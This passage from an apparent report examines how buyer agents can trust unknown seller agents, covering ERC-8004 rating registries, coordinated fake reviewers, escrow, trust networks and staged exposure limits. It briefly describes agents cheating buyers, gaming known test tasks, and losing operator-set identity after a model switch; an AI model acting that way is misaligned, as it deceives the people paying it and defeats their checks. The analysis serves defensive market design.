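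*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent's continuity by its identity, memory and code. An agent can switch to a different model or harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools) and remain the same agent, if someone with the authority to do so approves the switch. This definition suits an owner who wants an assistant to finish a job it started under an older model. It is less useful to a buyer, because the model and harness still affect what the agent does and how well it does it.

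*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that when a provider changes the model behind a listing, the old evidence should expire and the agent should have to prove itself again. The standing example suggests when this is worthwhile. In that example, a check that costs 2 is better than blind trust unless *p* is above about 0.93. Suppose a seller has always delivered, but one update in ten turns such a seller into a bad one. After an update, the buyer's estimate of *p* cannot be above 0.9, however long the record is, so the buyer should check the next delivery. If fewer than one update in 15 goes wrong, the buyer can skip the check.

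Treating every updated agent as a newcomer would be too harsh. In Friedman and Resnick's formula, when a tenth of players leave each round, the loss rises from about 5 to 11 per cent if updates force another tenth to start again. Operators would also put off useful updates, including security fixes, to keep their records. One check after an update is much less of a burden than a new round of dues.

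The buyer also has to find out that something changed, and a seller whose agent got worse has little reason to mention it. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to measure such changes. Testers compare the agent's behaviour under the old and new models, and count a difference as real only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same model. They can use the agent's own account, a separate model's opinion, and tasks with known answers. The agent's own account is the least useful to a buyer, because the agent is the thing being tested. Tasks with known answers can also mislead if a dishonest operator recognises the test orders and fills those properly.

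A familiar manner is weak evidence that an agent has kept the same identity. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that an agent could resume a seemingly normal conversation while identifying itself as the underlying model instead of the character its operator had set up. The experiments covered one model family in one set-up, so they don't show how common this is. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) compared how well different models keep to an identity installed by their operators, and found that agents left out some parts of that identity but not others. An agent may therefore keep its name and style but lose, say, an instruction to refund failed orders.

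Whether the fear of losing a reputation deters an agent from cheating depends on its owner. Gatta and colleagues distinguish an agent's identity in a protocol from the economic identity of whoever is behind it, and note that ERC-8004 provides only the first. It records each agent as a token that the owner can sell, so an agent's good reputation and ratings can pass to a new owner.

Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which sellers that can sell their names when they leave have a reason to stay honest until then, which eases the problem of the last period. But the best offer may come from a cheat, and this tends to happen in the same markets where a good record makes cheating more tempting. In the earlier table, when β is 0.8, a name that brings in one unit of business is worth 0.50 to an honest owner and 0.60 to a cheat, so the cheat can outbid the honest buyer.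 When β is 0.95, the name is worth 2.00 to an honest owner and 0.62 to a cheat, so the honest buyer wins.

A registry could serve both uses by keeping two records for each agent. One would track the owner through every update and change of name, so a developer whose first agent stole from buyers could not get a clean record by releasing a second. The other would list deliveries by version, so good work under last month's model would count for less once the model changed. If the agent were sold, the first record would switch to the new owner's history, and buyers would know to check the next order.

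## Can an agent rely on the ratings in today's open registries?

A record deters cheating only if buyers can find it and have reason to believe it. ERC-8004 is meant to provide such records for agents that have never met. It is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for other blockchains that run the same kind of programs. By May 2026 its registries held about 155,000 ratings. Almost none came with evidence of a purchase, and an agent that simply averages them learns very little about whether a seller will deliver.

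### What ERC-8004 records and what it leaves to others

Ethereum's *ERC 8004* describes three public registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token points to a file in which the owner describes the agent and lists the addresses where other software can reach it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each rating has the rater's wallet address, a number and optional labels such as "quality" or "uptime". The rater can also link to a longer report with proof of payment.
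- The validation registry is for independent checks. An agent asks a validator to examine a piece of work, for instance by running the job again, and the validator records a result from 0 to 100.

The validation registry is hardly in use. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves it out because the registry held too little data. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no confirmed copy of it on any of the three blockchains they studied. A draft extension, *ERC-8294*, covers the use of several validators, but for now a buyer has only the ratings.

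The standard does not process payments, punish dishonest validators or guarantee that an agent can do what its file claims. It also has no official score. An agent's average rating is available on request, but whoever requests it has to choose whose ratings to include. An unfiltered average can be distorted by Sybil identities, according to the specification. A post on the design in the forum thread *ERC-8004* explains that people were expected to combine many ratings and give more weight to reputable raters.

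The rule about who may rate an agent has become looser. In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), a seller had to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the job. This gave dishonest sellers some control over who could complain, and they could still authorise their own fake clients. A contributor to another part of the *ERC-8004* forum discussion argued that the requirement merely discouraged feedback. The registry now in use accepts ratings from any wallet except those of the agent's owner and approved operators, according to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026). An owner can get around this rule by opening another wallet.

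Some early ratings do not describe a purchase. In one from 30 January, shown in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), the rater gave an agent 80 points and predicted that standardised agent interactions would "change the industry". Another record on Quicknode, from a week later, shows a different agent receiving 100 points and the labels "gas-efficient" and "secure", with a comment praising the standard's governance features.

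### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating from each registry's launch, in late January or early February 2026, to 13 May. They counted 173,473 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
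| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without payment proof or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no link to a description, and on BNB Smart Chain most agents shared a template description that called them trading bots. The researchers counted services that owners had listed, without confirming that they worked, although the paper's summary calls these services "live". The share of agents a buyer could use may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

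Combining the paper's counts leaves only about 1,230 agents, or 0.7 per cent of the total, with both a listed service and at least one rating from a reviewer the researchers had not flagged. Even those ratings rarely came with evidence of a deal.

A reviewer might have bought something without attaching the proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone a payment of the type that x402 uses. Only 6.2 per cent had, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. The public record cannot confirm that the others bought anything, although some may have paid in another way or from another wallet.

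OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found the same basic pattern in a separate count of Ethereum up to 9 June. About 95 per cent of agents there had no recorded clients, and agents rarely rated each other. The registries may have changed since May, but *AgentValve*, published in October, still relies on the figures from Xiong and colleagues.

### How the researchers identified coordinated reviewers

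A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, then who had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers as coordinated if their wallets led back to the same source, whether on one blockchain or across several.

This method can flag honest people. Many customers of a cryptocurrency exchange receive their first funds from the same exchange wallet, and the paper mentions no step to exclude such wallets. The researchers did exclude funding by smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but exchanges commonly pay out from ordinary wallets. Platforms could cause the same error. For example, one account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If a platform like this also sent each user a little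 money for fees, its independent users would look like one group. Tracing the money back through several senders makes such accidental links more likely.

The method also misses some fakes. A careful fraudster can fund each wallet from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten ratings of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction.

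The reviewers' behaviour provides separate evidence, which is strongest on BNB Smart Chain. Twenty reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings there, nearly three-quarters of the blockchain's total. They gave a score of 70 in 73 per cent of their ratings and posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. Independent customers seem unlikely to produce this pattern. On Base, the published example covers only 800 of about 123,000 ratings, so the 86.8 per cent figure there depends much more on the funding method.

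However, coordinated ratings are not always fraudulent. An automated service that tests thousands of agents would also use several wallets and repeat the same labels. Among Ethereum agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the score by a median of 11 points, as expected from paid praise. On BNB Smart Chain, they had lowered it by 9 points. The lower scores could come from an attack on rivals or from a strict or careless scoring program.

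A buyer does not need to settle this question, because even if every flag were wrong, about 99 per cent of the ratings would still lack any evidence that the rater had dealt with the agent.

### How one rating can change a score

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and buyers trust agents that average at least 90. If 100 is the highest possible rating, the number of top ratings needed to reach 90 is

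*n*(90 − *m*)/(100 − 90), rounded up

An agent with one rating of 80 therefore needs one top rating, while an agent with 50 ratings that average 85 needs 25. Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed one top rating, because most agents had so few ratings. The median fee for posting that rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

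The registry does not limit ratings to 100, so a simple average is even easier to manipulate. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Anyone reading the registry can prevent this by ignoring ratings outside the normal range, as Quicknode's explorer does. Inconsistent use of labels is harder to correct. For instance, some people rated from 0 to 5 under the label "review", and others from 0 to 100.

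When good ratings are this easy to get, a high score can be a bad sign. Suppose that 80 per cent of sellers are honest, but only 60 per cent of the honest ones bother to get a score above 90, while 90 per cent of the cheats do. A seller with a score above 90 then has a 0.73 probability of being honest. The buyer in the standing example needs at least 0.75, so on average the buyer would profit from trusting a random seller but lose money by trusting a highly rated one. Nobody has measured these shares in an agent market, and Xiong and colleagues did not study whether manipulated scores had cost any buyer money.

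Cheap ratings also make reputation a weaker deterrent. In the running example, reputation deters cheating only if starting again under a new name costs the cheat about 11, but rebuilding a good average in these registries costs a few cents.

### Why honest buyers rate too little

The specification calls reputation signals a "public good", but honest buyers have little reason to supply them. If a seller cheats a buyer in the standing example, a warning could save the next buyer 30 but would not recover the first buyer's 30. A buyer that cares only about its principal's money will therefore not write the warning, even if writing it costs only 1. The same is true of praise, which may also tell competitors about a good supplier.

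The fee for posting a rating on Ethereum can alone be enough to stop an agent from rating a small purchase. An agent that buys data for 5 cents would pay more than that to rate the seller. De Rossi and colleagues listed incentives for feedback only as a possible future addition to the standard.

A seller that fakes its own ratings gets the whole benefit, so it has a strong reason to pay the fee. Lower fees therefore encourage fake ratings more reliably than honest ones, because honest raters still gain nothing from rating. Consistent with this, flagged reviewers wrote 41 per cent of the ratings on Ethereum but more than 90 per cent on the two cheaper blockchains. This is weak evidence, though, because it covers only three blockchains and their users differ.

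Software can make rating almost effortless. For *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) built an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code that passes each web search or tool call to a small language model, which writes a rating. A developer could switch this on for all its agents, but would still need a reason to share the ratings with outsiders. Fraudsters can also automate ratings.

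### What eBay had that the registries lack

Ratings on eBay were useful despite similar problems. In an experiment by Resnick and colleagues, a dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards under his old name and under new ones. Buyers paid 8.1 per cent more under the old name, and because the dealer described and posted every lot himself, the premium came from the record attached to that name. In a smaller test, however, one or two negative ratings did not noticeably reduce what buyers paid new sellers.

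The dealer had earned his record through real sales. Feedback on eBay came from the other party to a transaction, and a seller who faked a sale would normally have to pay eBay's fees. In ERC-8004's registries, a stranger can rate an agent without any transaction. The dealer's premium shows what buyers will pay for a record they find credible, and it would be a mistake to expect them to pay as much for a high score in an open registry.

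Even genuine ratings can be inflated when unhappy buyers stay silent. Because blockchain payments are public, a registry could count silent buyers too, as Nosko and Tadelis's correction for eBay does. If 1,000 wallets have paid a seller, ten have left praise and 990 have left no rating, some of the silent buyers may have been unhappy. However, the number of wallets can understate the number of buyers because agents sometimes share one, and a seller can add both customers and praise by paying itself.

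### Would the proposed repairs work?

#### Ratings tied to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. At present, raters can attach a payment proof, but nobody checks it. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6 per cent of the 770 ratings with a payment proof, the same share as among ratings without one.

The paper concludes that the unchecked proofs are worthless, but its data suggest another possibility. All 669 proofs that gave an x402 payment number matched a real payment, and 668 of those payments went into one marketplace's escrow. At least 600 flagged ratings therefore pointed to real payments. The coordinated reviewers may have paid, they may have copied other people's payment numbers, or the funding method may have wrongly flagged a platform's actual customers. If they did pay, a payment requirement alone will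 not stop coordinated reviewers.

A seller can fake a completed escrow job by hiring itself through a second wallet and approving the work, and it recovers everything except the fees. This is a problem for a developer's proposal, later in the forum thread *ERC-8004*, to base reputation on completed escrow jobs and forfeited deposits. The developer argues that nobody can fake these because each one is a transaction on the blockchain.

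Those fees make a fake record expensive. Suppose an order in the standing example costs 20 and the marketplace keeps 5 per cent. Each fake order then costs the seller 1, so 15 fake orders are worthwhile if they persuade one victim to hand over 20. A buyer should therefore judge a record by the total fees paid to build it, not by the number of ratings. Even a record that cost more than 20 is not fully safe, because a cheat can show it to many buyers at once.

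A marketplace could also use its fees to encourage honest ratings. If it refunded half the fee to any buyer that left a rating, good or bad, real customers would have a reason to leave one, and a fake order would still cost half the fee. Some buyers might submit a random rating to collect the refund, so the marketplace would need to check some of the ratings.

Registries would also have to match payments to agents, which is difficult. When a buyer pays through an escrow, the money goes to a shared account, and the seller may later receive it at an address that is not in the registry. Another contributor to the thread points out that a company's payments may carry the signature of the financial firm that holds its money. The company's history then accumulates under that firm's key, and the company could lose that history by changing firms.

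#### Weighting by the rater's standing

The simplest way to limit a rater's influence is to count only one rating per wallet for each agent. This would have removed about 87 per cent of the ratings by the group of 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, because they rated the same agents repeatedly. It would have removed none of the 800 ratings from the 80 wallets on Base, which each rated ten agents once. Counting one rating per funder would work in both cases, as long as the researchers could trace the money. But it would also treat independent people who use the same exchange as one rater.

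Using the median instead of the average would stop one extreme rating from deciding the result, but three fake ratings could still outvote an agent's two real ones. Requiring many ratings does not help much either, because a thousand cost less than $3 on Base. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) makes a similar point about any rule that depends on a minimum number of participants, and proposes limits on the share held by one party or one cluster of connected parties.

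Quicknode gives less weight to ratings from wallets with little history. This makes hurried fraud harder, but a patient fraudster can prepare wallets months in advance, and honest newcomers lose influence too. A rater's weight could instead depend on how others rate it, but fake raters can praise each other, so the calculation has to start with raters the buyer already has reason to trust, such as other agents from the same developer. *AgentValve* builds on this idea by limiting how much trust a group of fakes can gain from honest agents.

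Combining an agent's ratings from several blockchains, as *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes, would give buyers more ratings without making the ratings more reliable. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two scores. They warn that sharing scores now would spread manipulation from the weakest blockchain to the others.

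#### Shared community records

Chard and colleagues built Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool, website or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Scores run from 0 to 1. An unrated entry starts at 0.5 with zero confidence, which distinguishes it from one that many people have rated average. One completely negative rating lowers a newcomer's score only to 0.458. Ten perfect ratings in quick succession raise it to about 0.82.

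Ratings lose half their weight every three days. After 12 days without new ones, the score of 0.82 drops to about 0.52. This decay is useful when a developer may change an agent overnight, but it makes a reliable seller with few customers look like a newcomer.

The researchers tested Cairn's scoring method in simulations with agents that lied, attacked others' scores or behaved well before failing. The method worked while most raters were honest but failed when the share of dishonest raters approached half. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, flagged reviewers wrote more than 90 per cent of ratings. If those flags are mostly right, the method would have failed there without some way to keep fake raters out.

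Too much caution also damaged the shared record. The system identified liars almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random, but it identified almost none when they dealt only with partners whose score and confidence were high enough. Nobody tried the doubtful agents, so there was no new evidence about them, which is the hot stove effect across a whole community. Choosing better-rated partners more often, but not exclusively, worked nearly as well as choosing at random.

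Badly rated tools were also harder to find in Cairn's live records. When Chard and colleagues searched the records by describing a task, the tool that an agent had actually used appeared among the first five results 72 per cent of the time if its ratings were generally good, but only 34 per cent of the time if they were mostly bad. Reports of failure tended to be worded less like the task description. An agent that searches for a supplier this way may therefore miss the warnings it most needs, and should look up each candidate by name before paying.

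## How should an agent treat a counterparty with no usable record?

Hardly any of the agents that Xiong and colleagues counted had a usable rating, and registrations keep growing. *AgentValve* cites a count of more than 550,000 by October 2026. A buyer agent that refused everyone without a record would exclude nearly the whole market, including honest newcomers. It can instead adjust how much it risks, which most of the calculations so far have treated as fixed.

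### Starting small

In the standing example, a buyer that wants five orders from one seller needs an honest share of 0.375 if the first order is full-sized. If the first order is a tenth of that size, the buyer risks 3 to gain 1 on that order and 40 on the other four, so an honest share of 0.07 is enough. A smaller first order lowers the threshold further.

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long partnership in which neither side knows whether the other can be trusted. The partners set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. According to a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, the stakes in the most efficient arrangements generally start low and grow, and trustworthy and untrustworthy partners can soon be told apart. Trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.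 If the partners can renegotiate as they learn, they still start small, but telling the two kinds apart takes longer.

The stakes must not rise too fast, however. On an order a tenth of the usual size, a cheat can take 2. If it delivers instead, it earns 1 now and can take 20 from the next, full-sized order, so all but the most impatient cheats will deliver and wait. Let β again be the value today of earning 1 at the next deal. With these payoffs, a cheat gives itself away at once only if each order is at most

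1/(2β)

times as large as the one before. If β is 0.25, orders can double each time, so the buyer's exposure could go from 3 to 6, 12, 24 and 30. A cheat with a β of 0.4 would deliver the small orders on this schedule and cheat once they were large. A seller with a β above 0.5 has enough to lose to stay honest, as long as the relationship has no known end. The buyer seldom knows β, so any schedule is partly a guess.

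An agent that cheats can also leave and start again with a buyer that knows nothing about it. *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) models communities where people meet at random, cannot see each other's past, and choose whether to stay together. Some people care only about the present, while the rest are patient enough to cooperate. New partners test each other first and cooperate fully if the test succeeds.

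In this model, cooperation depends on some people being impatient. Because of them, everyone tests new partners, and the prospect of being tested again deters patient people from cheating and leaving, much as dues do in Friedman and Resnick's model. If nearly everyone were reliable, nobody would test, and a cheat could go from one trusting partner to the next. Agents in a market that has become more honest therefore still have to test newcomers.

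### A limit that makes cheating unprofitable

A buyer can also set the first exposure so low that cheating does not pay for a new name. In the standing example, a cheat keeps 20 of the 30 that the buyer loses, or two-thirds. If a new identity costs 2 and the buyer risks *L*, cheating once and coming back under a new name earns the cheat

(2/3)*L* − 2

This is zero when *L* is 3, so a first exposure of at most 3 makes cheating and returning unprofitable, even for a cheat that ignores the future. Honest newcomers bear the cost of this protection. A newcomer spends 2 on its name and gains 1 from each order of this size, so it breaks even after two orders.

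The limit can grow as the name becomes more expensive to replace. Completed orders are easy to fake, so the buyer should again count the marketplace fees paid on them. Suppose a marketplace keeps 5 per cent of each order's price and a cheat would take the full price. If a seller has spent *K* on its name and fees, the safe exposure is 1.5*K*. An order at that limit has a price of *K* and adds 0.05*K* in fees, so each such order raises the limit by 5 per cent.

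| Orders completed | Cost of replacing the name | Highest safe exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| 48 | 20.8 | 31.2 |

A newcomer must complete 48 orders before it can take full-sized ones, which is slow. A stake counts the same way as fees, so depositing one speeds this up. A newcomer that deposits 18, for example, can take full-sized orders at once.

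The limit has to apply to the total that all buyers have at risk with that seller at one time. If ten buyers each risk 3 on the same new name, a cheat takes 20 from them and pays only 2 for another name.

A cheat can also get around the limit by using many names, if names are cheap. A hundred names are no more profitable than one if each costs 2, but a new wallet costs almost nothing. If names cost 0.05 each, a cheat with a hundred of them can take 200 from a single buyer and spend only 5. The buyer then loses 300, although it meant to limit its loss to 3.

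A buyer can limit its losses by treating all strangers whose owners it cannot tell apart as one counterparty and capping the total it risks on them. But the honest strangers then have to share a small allowance, and other buyers are no safer.

### AgentValve's network of limits

*AgentValve*, by Zhang, Luo and Kate, proposes a shared limit for the whole market. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to certain others, and these limits form a network. A program on a blockchain allows a payment only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, directly or through other agents.

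Suppose agent E wants to pay 5 units to agent C, which it has never dealt with. E trusts agent B for at least 5 units, and B trusts C for at least 5.

1. E finds the route through B and submits it with the payment.
2. The program checks that both limits have 5 to spare, pays C, and reserves 5 on each limit.
3. E rates the work. A good rating frees the reserved amounts and gives E a direct limit of 5 towards C. A neutral rating only frees them. A bad rating removes 5 from both limits for good.
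4. If E has not rated the work by a deadline, anyone can have the program treat the rating as neutral.

C gets the money at once, so E does not get it back if the work is bad. The protection is for the market as a whole, because every payment from an honest agent to a dishonest one must use up trust that some honest agent extended to a dishonest one. The total that honest agents have at risk in payments at any moment therefore cannot exceed the total trust they have extended to dishonest agents. If two honest agents each trust a fraudster's group for 10, the group can put at most 20 at risk, however many fake agents it contains and however much they praise each other.

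Dishonest buyers might try to destroy honest agents' limits with bad ratings. A buyer usually has to pay honest sellers before it can do this, and if routes have up to ten links, it can remove at most $9 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays. The attack may still be cheap, because the buyer may get a refund or something useful for its money.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a local blockchain. They built a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, then added up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed at the original limit, but under a simple count of good ratings it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The mathematical proof already implied this result.

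The tests of ordinary payments are more informative. In the network built from real transactions, only half of 100 sampled payments went through under generous routing rules, although none was larger than about $12. Another 44 would have failed under any routing rules because the agents did not trust each other enough. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, every payment went through. The design might therefore work well in a mature market, but it would currently turn away many honest sellers.

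A new seller has no incoming trust, so it has to buy a starting limit from a TrustRoot, one of a few agents that the system's founders chose to trust. The seller pays a nonrefundable fee equal to the limit. In the standing example, a fee of 2 lets a newcomer receive payments of up to 2 at a time. This matches the limit worked out above, because an order with a price of 2 exposes the buyer to a loss of 3. To take a full-sized order straight away, the newcomer would have to pay 20, and it would need two such orders to earn that back. Each TrustRoot also has a budget, so newcomers may have to wait.

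The guarantee has three important gaps:

- It limits the amount at risk at one moment, not the total that cheats can steal over time. If buyers discover a fraud only after the deadline, the neutral rating restores the limit and the cheat can use it again.
- Good ratings raise a seller's limits, so a patient cheat can build them up and then use them all at once.
- It covers payments only. In the standing example, 10 of the buyer's loss of 30 comes from using the bad work, and no payment limit prevents that.

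### What a stranger can offer instead of a record

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) distinguishes six bases on which one agent can trust another. A newcomer lacks only reputation and may be able to offer any of the other five.

| Basis | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Brief: a credential from a third party | An auditor's certificate that an agent passed a security test | Whether the auditor was careful and the agent still behaves the same way |
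| Claim: the agent's own description | An AgentCard, the profile file in A2A, Google's standard for messages between agents | Whether the description is true |
| Proof: cryptographic evidence of what a program did | Evidence that the agreed program produced this result from this data | Whether it was the right program for the job |
| Stake: money the agent can lose | A deposit that the seller forfeits for a wrong result | Who detects the wrong result, and whether cheating pays more than the deposit |
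| Reputation: a history of feedback | Buyers' ratings of an online shop | Whether the ratings are genuine, and how the first buyer should decide |
| Constraint: technical limits on what the agent can do | A sandbox that keeps a seller's code away from the buyer's files | Whether the work done inside those limits is any good |

Hu and Rong conclude that none of the six is enough alone. They recommend requiring proof and stake before any action that could do serious harm, with credentials and reputation as supplements. Their rule is to assume nothing, then add the smallest assumption that lets the task go ahead. This is sensible for software and payments, but they compared designs without testing which combinations work. Proof also requires a task that someone can specify exactly, so it can't establish that a Finnish translation reads well.

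Proof of identity or payment authority is especially easy to mistake for evidence of quality. AP2, a payment standard from Google, PayPal and others, uses a signed "mandate" to record what a person has authorised an agent to buy. A shop can use the mandate to show that a customer agreed to an order but, as Hu and Rong point out, it does not show that the agent's reasoning was correct. Similarly, a verified company name gives the buyer someone to sue, which may deter fraud, but the company can still be bad at translation. A buyer agent should therefore work out which kind of loss each piece of evidence makes less likely.

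*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows how genuine evidence can fail to settle a disagreement. Suppose a seller and a buyer both tell their agents that the buyer should keep 20 per cent of a product's value. The seller's agent estimates the value at 100 and asks for 80. The buyer's agent estimates it at 90 and will pay no more than 72. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule does not help, because the agents disagree about the value, but evidence about the information behind the seller's estimate might.

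In Xie's model, the seller pays a fixed cost to provide such evidence and chooses to do so only if its profit rises by more than that cost. This suggests that verification will appear first among sellers with large or frequent sales, especially if their buyers would otherwise refuse to deal. A newcomer needs the evidence most but may have only one small order over which to spread the cost.

Xie also finds that sellers provide too little verification when they ignore the inspection costs it saves buyers, and can provide too much when it helps them charge more.

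### Escrow, and who judges the work

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for Ethereum, describe a minimal form of escrow:

1. The buyer creates a job with a deadline and names an evaluator.
2. The buyer and seller agree on a price, and the buyer pays it into the escrow program.
3. The seller does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
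4. The evaluator accepts the work, and the program pays the seller, or rejects it, and the program refunds the buyer.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

Once the money is in escrow, the buyer cannot take it back on its own, which protects a seller that has started work. But the standard has no appeals process, so the outcome depends on the evaluator.

The buyer may name itself as evaluator, so a dishonest buyer could receive a good translation, reject it and get its money back. The buyer also gets its money back if the evaluator doesn't answer by the deadline. An independent evaluator removes the buyer's conflict of interest but creates other risks. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator or secretly be the evaluator. An attacker could also fill the pool of evaluators with fake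 identities, or insert its own evaluator by getting a transaction processed before the one that assigns an evaluator.

An honest evaluator does not have to be very accurate to deter cheating. In the running example, the price is 20 and good work costs the seller 10. Suppose the evaluator rejects 10 per cent of good work and accepts 20 per cent of junk. Good work then earns the seller 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 on average, and junk earns 0.2 × 20 = 4. A seller that can do the work gains more by doing it, even if it has no record and no future orders to lose. Cheating pays better only if the evaluator accepts more than 40 per cent of junk.

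A fraudster that cannot do the work would still gain 4 per attempt. If sellers also put down a deposit of 5 and lose it when the evaluator rejects their work, the fraudster gains nothing on average. The deposit costs an honest seller 0.5 per order on average, because the evaluator occasionally rejects good work.

Keeping the evaluator honest is harder. A proposal in the forum thread *ERC-8183* would have evaluators deposit a stake, wait through a warm-up period, and receive jobs at random so that the buyer cannot choose its own evaluator. The stake has to be larger than the gain from corruption. An evaluator with 50 open jobs priced at 20 each could collect nearly 1,000 in bribes, so a stake adequate for one job would be far too small. The scheme also needs someone to decide when an evaluator was wrong.

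For some tasks, a program can check the seller's work. In the experiments described in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), sellers calculated digital fingerprints of documents, and an evaluator program repeated the calculation before accepting the answer. Nobody can bribe such a program, but this one had to redo the whole job. Automatic checking is most useful when it takes much less work than the task itself, as when a buyer runs tests on new code.

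Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest judging only disputed jobs. The seller puts down a deposit, and the contract treats the work as good unless the buyer objects within a set period and puts down a matching deposit. If a program cannot settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents does. This avoids reviewing every job, but it is better suited to faults that show up quickly. The owner of a stolen photograph, for example, may not complain for months. Tomašev and colleagues would then lower the seller's reputation, but that would not deter a seller that has already changed its name.

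### Giving a stranger access in steps

A stranger may need access to the buyer's files or accounts as well as its money. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose graduated authority. An agent that has earned little trust would work under close supervision, with a cap on the value of its transactions, and would get more freedom as its reputation improved.

Permissions also depend on the task. For routine work that is easy to undo, an agent can have standing permission if, for example, it holds a current safety certificate. For high-stakes work, it gets only the access it needs, only while it needs it, and sometimes only after a person approves. If it hires a subcontractor, it can pass on only the part of its access that the subcontractor needs. A translator hired by a shop could read the product descriptions but could not see customer records or publish anything.

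Tomašev and colleagues propose automatically cancelling an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly drops, but in today's registries a rival could cause such a drop with a fake rating that costs a few cents. They would also let agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention, but Gatta and colleagues show that a good record can make cheating more tempting. A buyer should therefore widen a seller's authority based on work the buyer has checked itself and what the seller stands to lose, and should always keep some limit on that authority.

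### A default policy for strangers

Ethereum's specification for ERC-8004 calls for security "proportional to value at risk". The price alone is a poor measure of that value, since a cheap mistake can be expensive to undo, and the right precaution also depends on what a check costs. A buyer agent could handle strangers as follows:

1. Estimate the largest possible loss, including harm from using bad work.
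2. Keep that loss within a limit for this seller, and keep the total within a limit for all unidentified strangers together.
3. Buy a check whenever it costs less than the average loss it prevents, as long as the deal is still worth making.
4. If no check is cheap enough, make the deal smaller or split it into stages.
5. Ask the principal before taking any step that could cause a loss above the limit and cannot be undone.

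| Type of deal | A check is cheap | A check is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | Buy, then check the result automatically | Buy within the limit |
| Small but hard to undo | Check before using the result | Use a known supplier or decline |
| Large, with work that can be split | Use escrow and check every stage | Order a sample, then review part of each stage |
| Large, with work that cannot be split | Use escrow and check everything before paying | Use a known supplier or ask the principal |

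#### A 50-cent data query

Suppose an unknown seller offers a shop's agent a list of competitors' prices for 50 cents, and the list would be worth $1.50 to the shop. The agent can lose only the price, as with the 5-cent purchase earlier, so it breaks even on average if one such seller in three is honest. Checking the seller first is never worth more than 33 cents.

The agent should therefore buy the list and run tests that cost almost nothing, such as checking the format, looking for implausible prices and comparing a few entries with prices it already knows. AgentValve would be too expensive here, because its fee for a simple payment on Ethereum is roughly 4 to 21 cents. A $5 daily limit across all new sellers would cap the damage at ten bad purchases a day. If the agent expects to need a thousand lists, it should treat the purchase as a $500 deal and use the first list as a sample.

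The answer changes if the agent will use the list to reset the shop's prices and a false list could cost $100. If comparing two lists would reveal the error, buying the same data from another seller for 50 cents is worthwhile unless more than 99.5 per cent of sellers are honest. The two sellers may secretly be the same party, so the agent should also have a limit on how far it can change prices without asking a person.

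#### A 5,000-dollar contract

Suppose an unknown agent offers to translate the shop's whole catalogue into Finnish for $5,000. With the same proportions as in the earlier example, the shop gains $2,500 if the work is good and loses $7,500 if it is bad. The job is far above any sensible limit for a stranger, but it is easy to split.

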